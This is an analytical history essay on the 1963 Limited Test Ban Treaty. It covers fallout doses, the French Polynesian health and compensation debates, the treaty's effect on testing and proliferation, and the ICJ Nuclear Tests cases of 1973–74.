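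Carbon-14 has lasted longer than the rest of the fallout. Bombs make it when neutrons, mainly from fusion, strike nitrogen in the air, and people take it in with food. The average dose from it peaked at 7.7 μSv in 1964 and had fallen to about a quarter of that by 2000, mostly because the carbon moved out of the air into the oceans and other stores, so people took in less of it. Hardly any of it had decayed, because carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years.

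UNSCEAR bases its estimates of carbon-14 on fusion energy. France and China released 12.5 of the 251 Mt of fusion energy from all atmospheric tests, so they produced about 5 per cent of the carbon-14. By 1999 the average person had received about 1 mSv from all the tests. The committee expects another 2.5 mSv, most of it after 2200, when carbon-14 will be almost the only source left. Most of that future dose was already unavoidable when the treaty's negotiators met in Moscow.

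### How much of the fall the treaty explains

The first part of the decline in fallout resulted from a halt in testing that began before the treaty. The United States carried out its last open-air test on 4 November 1962 and the Soviet Union on 25 December, more than seven months before the signing. Debris stayed in the atmosphere for a little over a year on average, so doses would have fallen in 1964 and 1965 even without a treaty, provided that nobody resumed testing.

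The world dose had also fallen during the three powers' earlier pause, which no treaty required, from 60 μSv in 1958 to 19 μSv in 1960. It then rose almost sixfold by 1962, after the Soviet Union and the United States resumed atmospheric testing. The three powers did not resume such tests after 1963, and the treaty most plausibly made a difference by making that halt last.

Nobody can know how much the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would have tested in the atmosphere without the treaty, but their earlier tests give a rough idea. From 1954 to 1958 they exploded an average of 28 Mt a year in the atmosphere. At that rate they would have added 475 Mt between 1964 and 1980, more than the total yield of all atmospheric tests in history. The French and Chinese tests of those seventeen years added little more than the three countries would have in one year at that rate.

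That estimate is probably too high. The Americans had no military use for the largest yields, as Rusk told the Senate, and both sides might have tired of testing them. A more cautious estimate uses the underground tests of the three original parties. UNSCEAR puts their total yield at 86 Mt from 1,682 tests, most of them after the treaty. If the three had exploded even half of that in the open air, they would have added 43 Mt, still more than France and China did.

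Some of those tests would have taken place underground even without the treaty, since the Americans and Soviets had begun testing there before 1963. But designers kept underground yields low so that the rock would hold the debris, and they would have had less reason to limit them in the open air. Both estimates suggest that the treaty prevented more fallout than France and China produced, although the margin is uncertain.

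### Doses in French Polynesia

World averages do not show how much fallout landed near the test sites. France hung most of its Polynesian devices from balloons 220 to 500 metres up, which limited local fallout, and the wind normally carried the debris east over empty ocean. Only about 5,000 people lived within 1,000 kilometres of the site. But the wind sometimes changed direction, and in 1997 a French scientist identified the five tests that had given islanders the largest doses.

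The most detailed official estimates date from 2006, when the CEA reconstructed the doses for the defence ministry. It estimated that the Aldébaran test of July 1966 gave adults in the Gambier Islands 3 to 7 mSv, about 25 to 60 times the world average in the worst year for fallout, and gave children aged one to two 3 to 10 mSv. Children's thyroid doses were much larger because iodine-131 collects in that gland. For Gambier children, the estimate reached 98 mSv after a test in 1971.

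A test's yield did not reliably predict its local harm. Canopus, the 2.6 Mt hydrogen bomb, is not among the five tests. Centaure, on 17 July 1974, had a yield of only 4 kt, but its cloud drifted as far as Tahiti, where most of the territory's people lived, and rain brought the debris down. The official estimates for adults there range from 0.5 mSv near the capital, Papeete, to 3.6 mSv in the south-east.

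These figures matter for compensation, because in recent years claimants have needed a dose of at least 1 mSv in a year to qualify. Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, checked the CEA's work against hundreds of documents that France declassified in 2013. They also modelled the clouds' paths to estimate doses on islands with few or no measurements. They concluded that the official maximum doses for key tests might be too low by a factor of 2 to 10. They estimated that about 110,000 people, some 90 per cent of the population at the time, passed the threshold, whereas the official figures imply about 11,000.

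Most of the difference comes from Centaure. The official dose for adults near Papeete is half the threshold, so doubling it brings a large part of the population up to the scheme's threshold. The figure of 110,000 therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers reconstructed a single cloud. Many more people may have received 1 mSv, but this is a low dose, and the figure does not mean that 110,000 people became ill or were likely to.

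The French compensation committee, CIVEN, defends the official doses by saying that international experts validated them. France asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for a review in 2009, and the reviewers thought the real doses might be even lower than the French estimates. But Philippe and colleagues point out that the reviewers examined only the method and assumed that all the data and calculations were correct. The reviewers also said that nobody could quantify the uncertainties. The review therefore gives some support to the CEA's method, but none to the measurements that Philippe and colleagues dispute.

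### What the cancer studies found

French Polynesia has one of the highest rates of thyroid cancer in the world, and radioactive iodine can cause the disease, especially in people exposed as children. French researchers therefore began a case-control study in the early 2000s, comparing 229 people who had the cancer with 373 similar people who did not. *Behavior and Food Consumption Pattern of the French Polynesian Population* reports that this first phase of the study found a raised risk among exposed people even though their doses were low. But the researchers had little data to estimate each person's dose.

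In 2023, *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 patients, diagnosed between 1983 and 2016, with 555 other people. It used fallout estimates that researchers had revised upwards since the earlier study, and found no clear association between the dose to a person's thyroid and the risk of cancer. Its model attributed 2.3 per cent of the lifetime risk of these cancers to the French tests. This is the better estimate because the study was larger and drew on declassified reports from the time.

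Other evidence suggests that the tests caused only a small part of the excess. According to *OverView of infectious and non-infectious diseases in French Polynesia in 2025*, thyroid cancer was even more common in New Caledonia, another French territory in the Pacific, where nobody tested nuclear weapons. Ultrasound screening also finds tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Obesity and a high number of pregnancies, which are associated with the disease, are common in Polynesia.

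*Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992* examined the fourteen people who died of thyroid cancer in those years. All of them lived more than 1,000 kilometres from Moruroa and were at least 20 when the tests began. The distance is now weak evidence that fallout did not cause their cancers, because the cloud from the Centaure test reached Tahiti. Their ages are stronger evidence, since radioactive iodine mostly harms children.

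None of this proves that the tests did no harm. The studies cover only one of the 23 types of cancer listed in the French compensation law. The people of Gambier and Tureia, who lived closest to the explosions, were so few that even a considerable rise in their risk might not show up in statistics for the whole territory. The high dose estimates of Philippe and colleagues are compatible with the weak result of the thyroid study, because a low dose to a great many people may cause only a few extra cancers.

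### Compensation

France passed its first general compensation law in January 2010. If someone had been in the affected parts of Polynesia or Algeria during the testing and later developed a listed cancer, the state presumed that the tests were responsible unless it judged the risk from them "negligible". The authorities applied this exception to nearly all applicants. Between 2010 and 2017 they received 1,039 applications and paid compensation in 31 cases.

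Parliament removed the exception in February 2017. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, then advised that the state could reject a claim only if the illness came entirely from another cause or the person had received no radiation. Almost every eligible patient's claim would have succeeded under this test. But at the end of 2018 Parliament adopted the threshold of 1 mSv a year, and in June 2020 it extended the threshold to earlier claims through an amendment to a law on Covid-19. Philippe and colleagues note that 1 mSv is the limit French public health rules set for the general population.

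Parliament took up the question again in its 2025 inquiry, which heard the historians Regnault, Meltz and Pincé. The inquiry's chairman, Didier Le Gac, and its rapporteur, the Polynesian deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot, concluded that the compensation system had to change, and the inquiry held that the nation should ask for forgiveness. A bill followed on 2 December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (2025). Both chambers approved it unanimously at first reading. The government then tried and failed to rewrite it, and the deputies gave it final approval on 1 December 2026, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026).

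Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) reports that the new text drops the exposure threshold and reopens rejected claims, but tightens some rules on how long claimants must have stayed in Polynesia. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years. Until then, France had recognized and compensated 1,545 people, according to the campaign group ICAN France in LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026).

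Now that the threshold is gone, claimants depend much less on the disputed dose tables. If the thyroid study is right, France will pay many people who would have developed cancer anyway. The alternative is to make patients prove decades later what caused a tumour, which is rarely medically possible, and to rely on dose estimates from the state that carried out the tests.

### The areas around Lop Nor

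China exploded twice as many megatons as France, upwind of mainland towns, but there is far less information about who received the fallout. UNSCEAR had only limited data on local fallout from the 22 tests at Lop Nor. It gives doses for people in Gansu, the province to the east, but none for people in Xinjiang, where Lop Nor is.

Chinese estimates for towns in Gansu, 400 to 800 kilometres downwind, give an average dose of about 0.04 mSv from radiation outside the body, counting the three tests that accounted for more than 90 per cent of the dose there. A later study, which sampled the soil between 1987 and 1992, estimated that caesium-137 alone would give people in the north-west of the province between 1.5 and 10 mSv over the years. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the second adds up doses far into the future and the soil must also have held some caesium from other countries'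 tests. Still, the second is at least 37 times the first, so the lower estimate is weak evidence that doses were low.

People who lived closer to Lop Nor may have received higher doses than those in Gansu, but the Gansu figures cannot show how much higher. Six of the 22 tests were on the ground, which increases local fallout, but all six were fairly small, the largest about 300 kt. French records were also limited at first, and outsiders could challenge the official Polynesian doses only after France declassified its documents in 2013. Doses across a whole island group then turned out to be close to the threshold for compensation. UNSCEAR had no information on doses for people around Reggane, where France tested above ground in 1960 and 1961.

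### Who gained from the ban

Every explosion adds a little to the dose that people receive around the world, whoever sets it off. The original parties could therefore reduce the total by limiting their own tests, and the French and Chinese tests offset only part of that reduction. For global fallout, a ban among the largest polluters achieved most of what a universal ban would have, though this would not hold for a danger that one state could create by itself.

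The treaty also helped people who lived near the original parties' test sites. Around the Nevada site, 180,000 people had received an average of 2.8 mSv from American tests, nearly all of it by 1958. On Rongelap in the Marshall Islands, the Bravo test had exposed people to about 1.9 sieverts, hundreds of times the official doses in Gambier. Underground tests still leaked after 1963, but the original parties held no more open-air tests at these sites.

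French tests in Polynesia began three years after the treaty was signed. The official estimate is that an adult in Gambier received 3 to 7 mSv from the Aldébaran test alone, several times what the average person in the world had received from all countries' tests by 1999. Such doses add very little to a world total. In the French figures that UNSCEAR used, local exposures from all the Polynesian tests total 70 sieverts, equivalent to one microsievert each for 70 million people.

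Judged by world fallout alone, the treaty could reasonably be called a success by the late 1960s. South Pacific governments had good reason to judge it differently, because their people lived downwind of Moruroa and the treaty did not protect them from tests by France, which had not signed it. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice.

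## Whether the treaty slowed the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons

When Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans on 26 July 1963, he said it would reduce fallout, ease international tension, help keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and strengthen American security (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). He called it "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". But American and Soviet tests continued underground for almost three more decades. Few new countries built a bomb in that time, though most of those that abstained did so for reasons other than the treaty.

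### American and Soviet testing after 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about 70 per cent of their tests after signing the treaty.

| | Tests before the treaty | Tests after it | Yearly average before | Yearly average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 300 | about 730 | 17 | 25 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 495 | 16 | 18 |

The number of American tests before the treaty comes from Barnaby. The Soviet number adds two underground tests to the 219 atmospheric tests counted by UNSCEAR, because Barnaby, writing in 1973, knew of far fewer Soviet tests. The numbers after the treaty come from subtracting these from the totals of 1,030 American tests, which ended in 1992, and 715 Soviet tests, which ended in 1990. Other totals differ, partly because some lists count several devices fired together as a single test.

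In 1962, the year before the treaty, the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, and they never returned to that pace. Their explosions also became much smaller. By UNSCEAR's figures, the atmospheric tests of the three original parties had averaged almost a megaton, while their underground tests averaged about 50 kilotons.

Small tests were enough for most warhead design. In a February 1963 memorandum published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported a consensus that scientists could study most of the important principles effectively in tests below 3 kt. The Chiefs had a reason to stress this, because they were warning how much a country could learn from tests too small to detect. But the same finding applied to the underground tests that the LTBT allowed.

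The Americans were also well prepared for the change. In November 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe told the acting secretary of state that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield" (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In October 1961 Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy that underground testing would continue, although it cost more, so that the laboratories could improve their techniques in case atmospheric tests were banned. The following summer the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that such a ban would let the Americans keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

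The ban did hinder two kinds of work. The first was developing very large weapons. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, objected that an effective ban on all tests would preserve the Soviet lead in yields from 13 to 100 megatons. The LTBT had much the same effect at the top of that range, because nobody could contain explosions that large underground.

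The treaty also limited work on missile defence, since designers could no longer explode a warhead at high altitude to see how it would affect an incoming one. At the end of 1961, American and British experts feared that if the Soviets alone tested in the atmosphere, they could gain an overall advantage within two or three years, especially in missile defence. But in April 1962 American analysts concluded that a Soviet breakthrough was unlikely and that the United States could defeat a missile defence with decoys.

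France and China were therefore largely right that the treaty required only small sacrifices from the powers that negotiated it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs still maintained that American superiority depended on testing "in all environments", and they set conditions for supporting the treaty. Kennedy promised them an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing until 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, according to Burr and Montford. The Soviet Union probably had to adjust more, since it had done almost all its testing in the open air.

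Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty weakened later efforts at arms control because the public put less pressure on governments to ban all tests once the open-air explosions stopped. This is plausible, but nobody can show that continued pressure would have produced a total ban, which the dispute over inspections had already blocked for years.

### The French and Chinese hydrogen bombs

There is no sign that the treaty delayed China. On 28 June 1963, before Khrushchev had offered a partial ban, American intelligence agencies predicted in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that China would probably explode its first device in late 1964 or later. China tested in October 1964, early in that period. It exploded a full hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in June 1967, whereas the United States took more than seven years between its first nuclear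 explosion and its first thermonuclear one.

France took much longer to test its first thermonuclear device, until August 1968, but the treaty does not seem to be the reason. Burrows, Norris and colleagues, in a working paper on French testing, link that test to France's military uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, which started up only in April 1967. The CIA had already noted technical trouble at the plant in June 1963. France also did not have to stop testing for long. It finished its underground series in Algeria in 1966 and began testing in Polynesia that July, where it tested a fission warhead for missiles and then the fission device that would set off a hydrogen bomb.

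The treaty could have slowed France by cutting off foreign help. French officers had attended American tests in Nevada in 1957 and 1958, and had tried out their own shelters and instruments at one of them. But the United States had never shared warhead designs with France, and the French seem to have found another supplier for the components it withheld after 1963.

In February 1963 the US disarmament agency thought that a test ban might press France and China to bring their testing to an "early halt", but the CIA expected China to reject a total ban and France to stay out at least until it had a thermonuclear warhead for medium-range missiles. France tested such a warhead in 1970 and still did not sign the LTBT.

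### Countries that signed and could have built a bomb

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to Bunk History's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The difference is weak evidence that the treaty slowed the spread, because Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to describe the danger in strong terms. McNamara had told him a month earlier that the countries able to build a bomb probably would not all do so within ten years, because of the heavy cost and the likely international pressure.

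The intelligence estimate of June 1963 offers a better comparison. Besides China, it named seven countries that could develop nuclear weapons within a decade, and all seven signed the LTBT.

| | Time from decision to first test | What the CIA expected in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Unlikely to build a bomb | No weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Would probably try unless outsiders deterred it | Weapons, but no acknowledged test |
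| Sweden | 2–3 years | Uncertain | No weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Peaceful work only for the next few years | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Unlikely while Nehru was in power | Underground explosion in 1974, weapon tests in 1998 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Highly unlikely | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Unlikely within ten years | No weapons |

The agencies concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely in the next ten years, and their forecast did not depend on a treaty. They therefore already expected most of the restraint that followed. But the forecast covered only those ten years, and two other countries that joined the LTBT, Pakistan and South Africa, also built weapons later.

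The treaty could still have discouraged some governments by making the first test harder. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped to slow the spread of weapons, because underground tests were much more expensive. French costs in Polynesia partly support this view. In 1975, the first year of underground testing there, each underground test cost about three and a half times as much as an atmospheric one, and a country new to testing would have faced those initial costs. By 1978 an underground test cost about 35 million francs, a seventh of the 1975 figure and half the cost of an atmospheric test.

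Even so, the extra expense probably would not have stopped a government determined to have a bomb. The CIA described underground testing as "one road, albeit a bumpy one". It estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and judged that political and military motives would matter more than money.

Historians disagree most about West Germany. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the treaty was the one formal part of an otherwise unwritten settlement between Washington and Moscow. On his account, the Soviets accepted a free West Berlin and American troops in Germany in return for West Germany remaining without nuclear weapons. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, finds some support for this in the American records but considers it exaggerated. Harriman and McNamara were willing to discuss a broad settlement,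 but the Soviets refused to extend the talks to Western access to Berlin. Lahti also cites earlier work by George Quester, who thought that Moscow mainly wanted to make testing more damaging to China's prestige, and James Richardson, who thought that the Americans no longer needed a bargain over Berlin after the Cuban crisis.

Lahti's argument is more convincing, because Bonn continued to treat its nuclear status as unsettled. From December 1963 it refused to consider a non-proliferation treaty until NATO had created the multilateral force, and its hardest dispute with Washington over nuclear weapons came during the NPT negotiations.

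The LTBT added to West Germany's obligations. In 1954 Adenauer had promised his allies not to make nuclear weapons on German territory. The new treaty put West Germany under an obligation to the Soviet Union as well, and barred it from helping France with atmospheric tests. Bonn signed on 19 August 1963, after heavy American pressure and assurances that the treaty did not mean recognizing East Germany. But some German officials argued that signing conceded little, since a German or Franco-German weapon was politically and economically unfeasible anyway.

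Israel joined the treaty more readily, and the American ambassador reported that the Israelis thought they lost nothing by signing. The CIA expected them to continue their nuclear programme up to the point of testing, and then to test underground or leave the treaty. Israel acquired nuclear weapons without openly testing them. Kennedy had not relied on Israel's signature and kept pressing for inspections of the reactor at Dimona.

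According to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, American disarmament officials conceded in 1965 that even a ban on all tests could give no "iron-clad assurance", because a country could build and store weapons without testing them.

The treaty may have made more difference in Sweden. The Swedish government had several times seemed close to a decision on nuclear weapons, then put it off. The CIA expected pressure for a decision to grow if governments made no progress towards a test ban or wider disarmament. The LTBT was such progress, so it probably helped the Swedes who opposed a bomb. This is inferred from a forecast and does not show that Sweden would otherwise have built one. In Japan, public opposition to nuclear weapons was so strong that the agencies expected restraint with or without a treaty.

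### India's explosion in 1974

On 18 May 1974 India became the sixth country to explode a nuclear device. It set off the device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion a peaceful experiment. India had been a party to the LTBT for more than ten years. The treaty covers peaceful explosions too, but India could carry out this one without leaving the treaty because it was underground.

The date of India's nuclear explosion depended mainly on when its leaders chose to go ahead. American intelligence had thought it could come earlier. The CIA expected India to have a device by about 1968 if it decided in 1963 to build one. The agencies noted that a reactor supplied by Canada could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, once India had replaced the American heavy water, which came with restrictions on its use. They attributed India's restraint to Nehru's opposition, the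 cost, and the competing demands of the army and the economy.

The treaty may have influenced India's decision to test underground. India had signed it and wanted others to believe that the explosion was peaceful, so it had good reason to comply. But it might have tested underground anyway to protect its own people from fallout.

### Whether French and Chinese testing weakened the ban

France and China showed that a country could ignore the ban, build a hydrogen bomb and suffer few penalties. American officials feared that others would follow. According to an assessment published by the National Security Archive, a Chinese explosion would increase the pressure on other governments to seek nuclear weapons, for security or prestige. India is the best evidence for this fear. The CIA predicted in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would strengthen the Indians who wanted one of their own, though it did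 not expect them to prevail at once.

But India would have had the same reason to fear the Chinese bomb if China had signed the LTBT and tested its first device underground. The Chinese example may have encouraged the spread of weapons without doing much harm to the rule against atmospheric tests.

No signatory has openly tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere since the treaty took effect, as France and China did. India and Pakistan tested underground, and so did North Korea, which never joined the treaty. The isolation of France and China may have helped keep other countries from testing in the atmosphere, though later testers also had practical reasons to test underground, including secrecy.

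It is harder to establish how much the LTBT contributed to the NPT. The American disarmament agency had argued in February 1963 that a test ban would do little by itself to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but would improve the chances of other measures. Lahti agrees that the ban was a step towards non-proliferation, because it established cooperation between Washington and Moscow on the subject. In October 1963 Gromyko reportedly suggested a non-proliferation treaty that would not explicitly forbid NATO's multilateral force if the Americans promised that the force would never come into being, but they refused.

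The United States and the Soviet Union needed several more years to settle their dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how, between 1964 and 1966, they reached the agreement that made the NPT possible. They might have reached it without the LTBT, since both already wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring a bomb. China's first test, in 1964, gave both governments another reason to stop more countries from acquiring one, so the Chinese refusal may also have helped to bring about the NPT.

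## Pacific protest and the Nuclear Tests cases at the International Court of Justice

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tolerated French and Chinese testing after 1963, but governments in the South Pacific did not. They had no nuclear weapons to bargain with, and France had signed nothing that they could enforce against it. They protested at first. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand went to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, and argued that general international law already forbade the French tests. In December 1974 the court held, without ruling on that argument, that France had bound itself by announcing that its atmospheric tests were over.

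### The campaign before the lawsuits

New Zealand first wrote to the French government about the tests on 14 March 1963, before the LTBT existed and more than three years before France exploded anything in Polynesia. Other governments in the region joined in later. According to papers in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Cases* (1978), the South Pacific Forum, a meeting of the region's heads of government, took up the matter at its first session in August 1971 and again in 1972 and 1973. The UN environment conference in Stockholm adopted a resolution on nuclear tests in June 1972, and the General Assembly adopted further resolutions that November.

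Trade unions in Australia and New Zealand refused to handle French ships, aircraft and goods. Protesters sailed into the area France had closed for the tests. In 1972 a French minesweeper collided with the protest yacht Greenpeace III, and in August 1973 French sailors boarded it and beat its skipper, the Canadian David McTaggart. New Zealand complained because some of its citizens were on board. The French foreign ministry's reply is included in the International Court of Justice's *Documents Submitted to the Court After the Filing of the Memorial*. The ministry argued that a state may close part of the high seas for military exercises if it keeps the zone within reasonable limits, and that the New Zealanders had come to obstruct the tests, not to fish or follow a shipping route.

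The protests became a legal dispute after Labour parties led by Norman Kirk in New Zealand and Gough Whitlam in Australia won elections at the end of 1972. Australia had sent France notes of regret and concern for ten years, but on 3 January 1973 Whitlam's government told France for the first time that the tests were unlawful. Kirk's government did the same on 9 March. In April, New Zealand's deputy prime minister spent three days in Paris asking for an assurance that the atmospheric programme had ended, but did not get one. Both countries filed their cases on 9 May. No country could bring a similar case against China, which did not accept the Court's jurisdiction.

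### What the two countries claimed

Australia asked the Court to declare that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific were contrary to international law, and to order France to hold no more. New Zealand asked only for a declaration, but its wording was broader. It wanted the Court to find that French tests "that give rise to radio-active fall-out" violated its rights, which could include underground tests that leaked. It named five rights:

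- All states had a right that nobody carry out nuclear tests that cause fallout.
- All states had a right to an environment free of unjustified radioactive contamination.
- New Zealand had a right to keep radioactive material from nuclear tests out of its own territory and out of the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau.
- It had a right that any such material cause no harm there, including anxiety.
- It had a right to sail, fly and use the sea's resources on the high seas without interference from the tests.

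The right to a world without such tests depended on custom, law that grows out of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. New Zealand also had to show that it could sue over a duty that France owed to everyone. It cited the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, where the Court had said that states owe some obligations to the whole international community. The freedom of the seas was much older law. In 1970 and 1971 France had declared about 1.1 million square nautical miles dangerous for aircraft, an area half the size of Australia.

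The claim based on sovereignty did not require either country to prove that anyone had fallen ill. This helped them, because their own scientists had found little danger. After the French tests of 1973, New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory measured a peak of 0.17 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) per cubic metre of air at Auckland, compared with its reference level of 300 for a yearly average. It found more radioactivity on the Pacific islands, but no public health hazard there either. In a separate opinion published with the judgment in the Australian case, the French judge André Gros recalled that an Australian government committee had reported several times between 1967 and 1972 that the French tests posed no significant hazard to Australians (International Court of Justice, 1974).

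Australia and New Zealand therefore argued that any additional radiation might do some harm, so a state should not impose it on people who got nothing in return. This was reasonable as a rule of health protection, but a right to keep out every trace of debris was very broad. The Swedish judge, Sture Petrén, noted that any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads fallout over its whole hemisphere. If states had such a right, Australia had helped to violate its neighbours' rights by hosting British tests in the 1950s.

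### Whether the Court could hear the cases

The Court can decide a case only if both states have agreed to let it. Australia and New Zealand pointed to two such agreements. One was the General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, a 1928 treaty that all three countries had joined on 21 May 1931. Its Article 17 required them to submit disputes about their respective rights to judicial settlement. The other was the "optional clause" in the Court's Statute, which lets a state accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance by declaration.

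The French declaration was the weaker basis for jurisdiction. When France renewed it in 1966, the year it began testing in Polynesia, it excluded disputes about activities connected with national defence. New Zealand argued that this exclusion arose from France's changed attitude to NATO and did not apply to nuclear testing. This argument was hard to accept because France was testing to develop its nuclear deterrent.

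The applicants had a better case under the General Act, which they and France had joined, because France had attached no such exclusion to it. France replied that the Act was no longer in force, since it belonged to the League of Nations, the UN's defunct predecessor. Four judges later concluded that it was in force and was enough by itself to give the Court jurisdiction. Judge Gros thought it was formally in force but had hardly been used since 1939, so applying it against France imposed an obligation that no government still had in mind.

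On 16 May 1973 the French ambassador delivered a letter telling the Court that it was "manifestly not competent". France appointed nobody to represent it, filed no arguments and asked the judges to strike the cases off their list. When a state stays away, the Statute still requires the judges to satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded before ruling against it. The judges regretted France's absence and said it obliged them to make especially sure that they had all the available facts, and they later found the decisive ones in French press conferences.

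On 2 January 1974 France denounced the General Act and withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction under the optional clause. Britain denounced the Act a month later, and India had already declared that the Act had lapsed. A government has little need to denounce a treaty that is no longer in force, though France may have done so as a precaution. Its withdrawal did not affect the two pending cases, because the Court keeps the jurisdiction it had when a case began. But it prevented Australia and New Zealand from filing new cases if these failed.

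### The interim order and the tests that followed

Australia and New Zealand had both asked for protection while the Court considered their cases. On 22 June 1973 the Court ordered, by eight votes to six, that France should avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It issued a very similar order for New Zealand on the same day and by the same vote (Bishop, 1973).

Whitlam had announced the result a day early. At a lawyers' dinner in Melbourne on 21 June, he put his hand over a microphone and said that Australia would win by eight votes to six. His government said this was a guess based on its advisers' views. The Court investigated for nine months without identifying a source, then voted eleven to three to close the inquiry. Gros and Petrén thought it should have continued.

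France ignored the order. It set off its first explosion of the year on 21 July, less than a month later, and continued testing until the end of August. Kirk had sent the frigate Otago to the waters off Moruroa with a cabinet minister on board, and the frigate Canterbury later took its place. The ships could only witness the tests. France held another series of tests between June and September 1974.

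Lawyers at the time disagreed about whether interim orders bound the states that received them. The Court settled the question only in 2001, when it ruled in another case that such orders are binding. Either way, France could say that it did not have to obey a court without jurisdiction over it.

Petrén blamed the Court for leaving open whether it had jurisdiction. He had voted against the order because he thought the judges should have settled that first. They gave France until April 1974 to file a reply, although it had already refused to write one. In March 1974 they also voted against moving the case ahead of two fishing disputes. They lost the chance to rule on jurisdiction before that summer's tests, when a ruling for the applicants would have given the order more authority.

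### The judgment of December 1974

On 20 December 1974 the Court found, by nine votes to six in each case, that the claim "no longer has any object". It did not decide whether it had jurisdiction, whether the claims were admissible or whether the tests were lawful. It said it first had to determine whether a dispute still existed, and that any court has an inherent power to do this.

The Court then examined what the applicants really wanted. Australia had asked for a declaration as well as an order, but the judges treated the declaration as only a means of stopping the tests. They cited Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, who had complained at the hearings in July that France had given no "firm, explicit and binding undertaking to refrain from further atmospheric tests". The Court inferred that such an undertaking would have satisfied Australia. It read New Zealand's claim in the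 same way, although New Zealand had asked for only a declaration.

Since the aim of the cases was to end the tests, the judges looked at what France had said about ending them. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had become president in May 1974, and his government made several statements about this in the following months.

| Date in 1974 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office | France would be able to move to underground tests once the summer series was over |
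| 10 June | French embassy in Wellington | The coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last |
| 25 July | President | He had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 16 August | Defence minister | The government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 25 September | Foreign minister, at the United Nations | France could now continue underground and had taken steps to do so the next year |
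| 11 October | Defence minister | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

In New Zealand's case, the judges also counted a letter that Giscard d'Estaing had sent Kirk on 1 July, according to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*.

The Court treated these statements as unilateral declarations, by which a state binds itself without a treaty. It held that a public statement, oral or written, has this effect if the state intends to be bound. No other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in exchange. The Court based the obligation on good faith, the same principle that requires states to keep their treaties. Other governments may rely on such a declaration and demand that the state respect it. But the judges added that not every statement creates an obligation, and that a court should interpret narrowly any statement that limits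 the state's own freedom.

The Court concluded that France had legally committed itself to ending the tests. A president speaks for his country in foreign relations, and Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers had told the world that the tests would end. They must have expected other governments to rely on this. The commitment was binding even though France still denied that any rule of law had required it to stop. The Court also held that France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration", so it could not simply change its mind.

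France had therefore taken on an obligation to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The applicants had what they wanted, so there was no longer a dispute. The interim orders and Fiji's requests to join the cases lapsed. As a safeguard, the Court said the applicants could ask it to examine the situation if anything affected the basis of the judgment, even though France had denounced the General Act.

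### The case for a ruling on legality

Four of the six judges in the minority wrote a joint dissent in each case. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974) objected that the majority had rewritten New Zealand's claim. France and New Zealand had disagreed from the start about whether the tests were lawful, and still did, and Kirk's government had asked the court to rule on that question. The dissenters argued that a court may interpret a party's request but may not replace a clear request with a different one.

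The dissenters also pointed out that the French promise covered only future tests, not those from 1966 to 1974, including the ones France held in defiance of the interim order. A declaration that the past tests were illegal would have been a form of redress in itself. It could also have supported a later claim for damages, which New Zealand had expressly reserved the right to make since 1966.

Their complaint about procedure was just as serious. The Court had told the parties to address only jurisdiction and admissibility. It then decided the cases on the meaning of the French statements without hearing either side on what they meant. The majority answered that Australia had already commented on the first statement in court and on a later one in its Senate. But Australia had not known that its comments would decide the case. France also had no warning that the judges would declare it bound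 by its statements without first establishing that they had jurisdiction over it.

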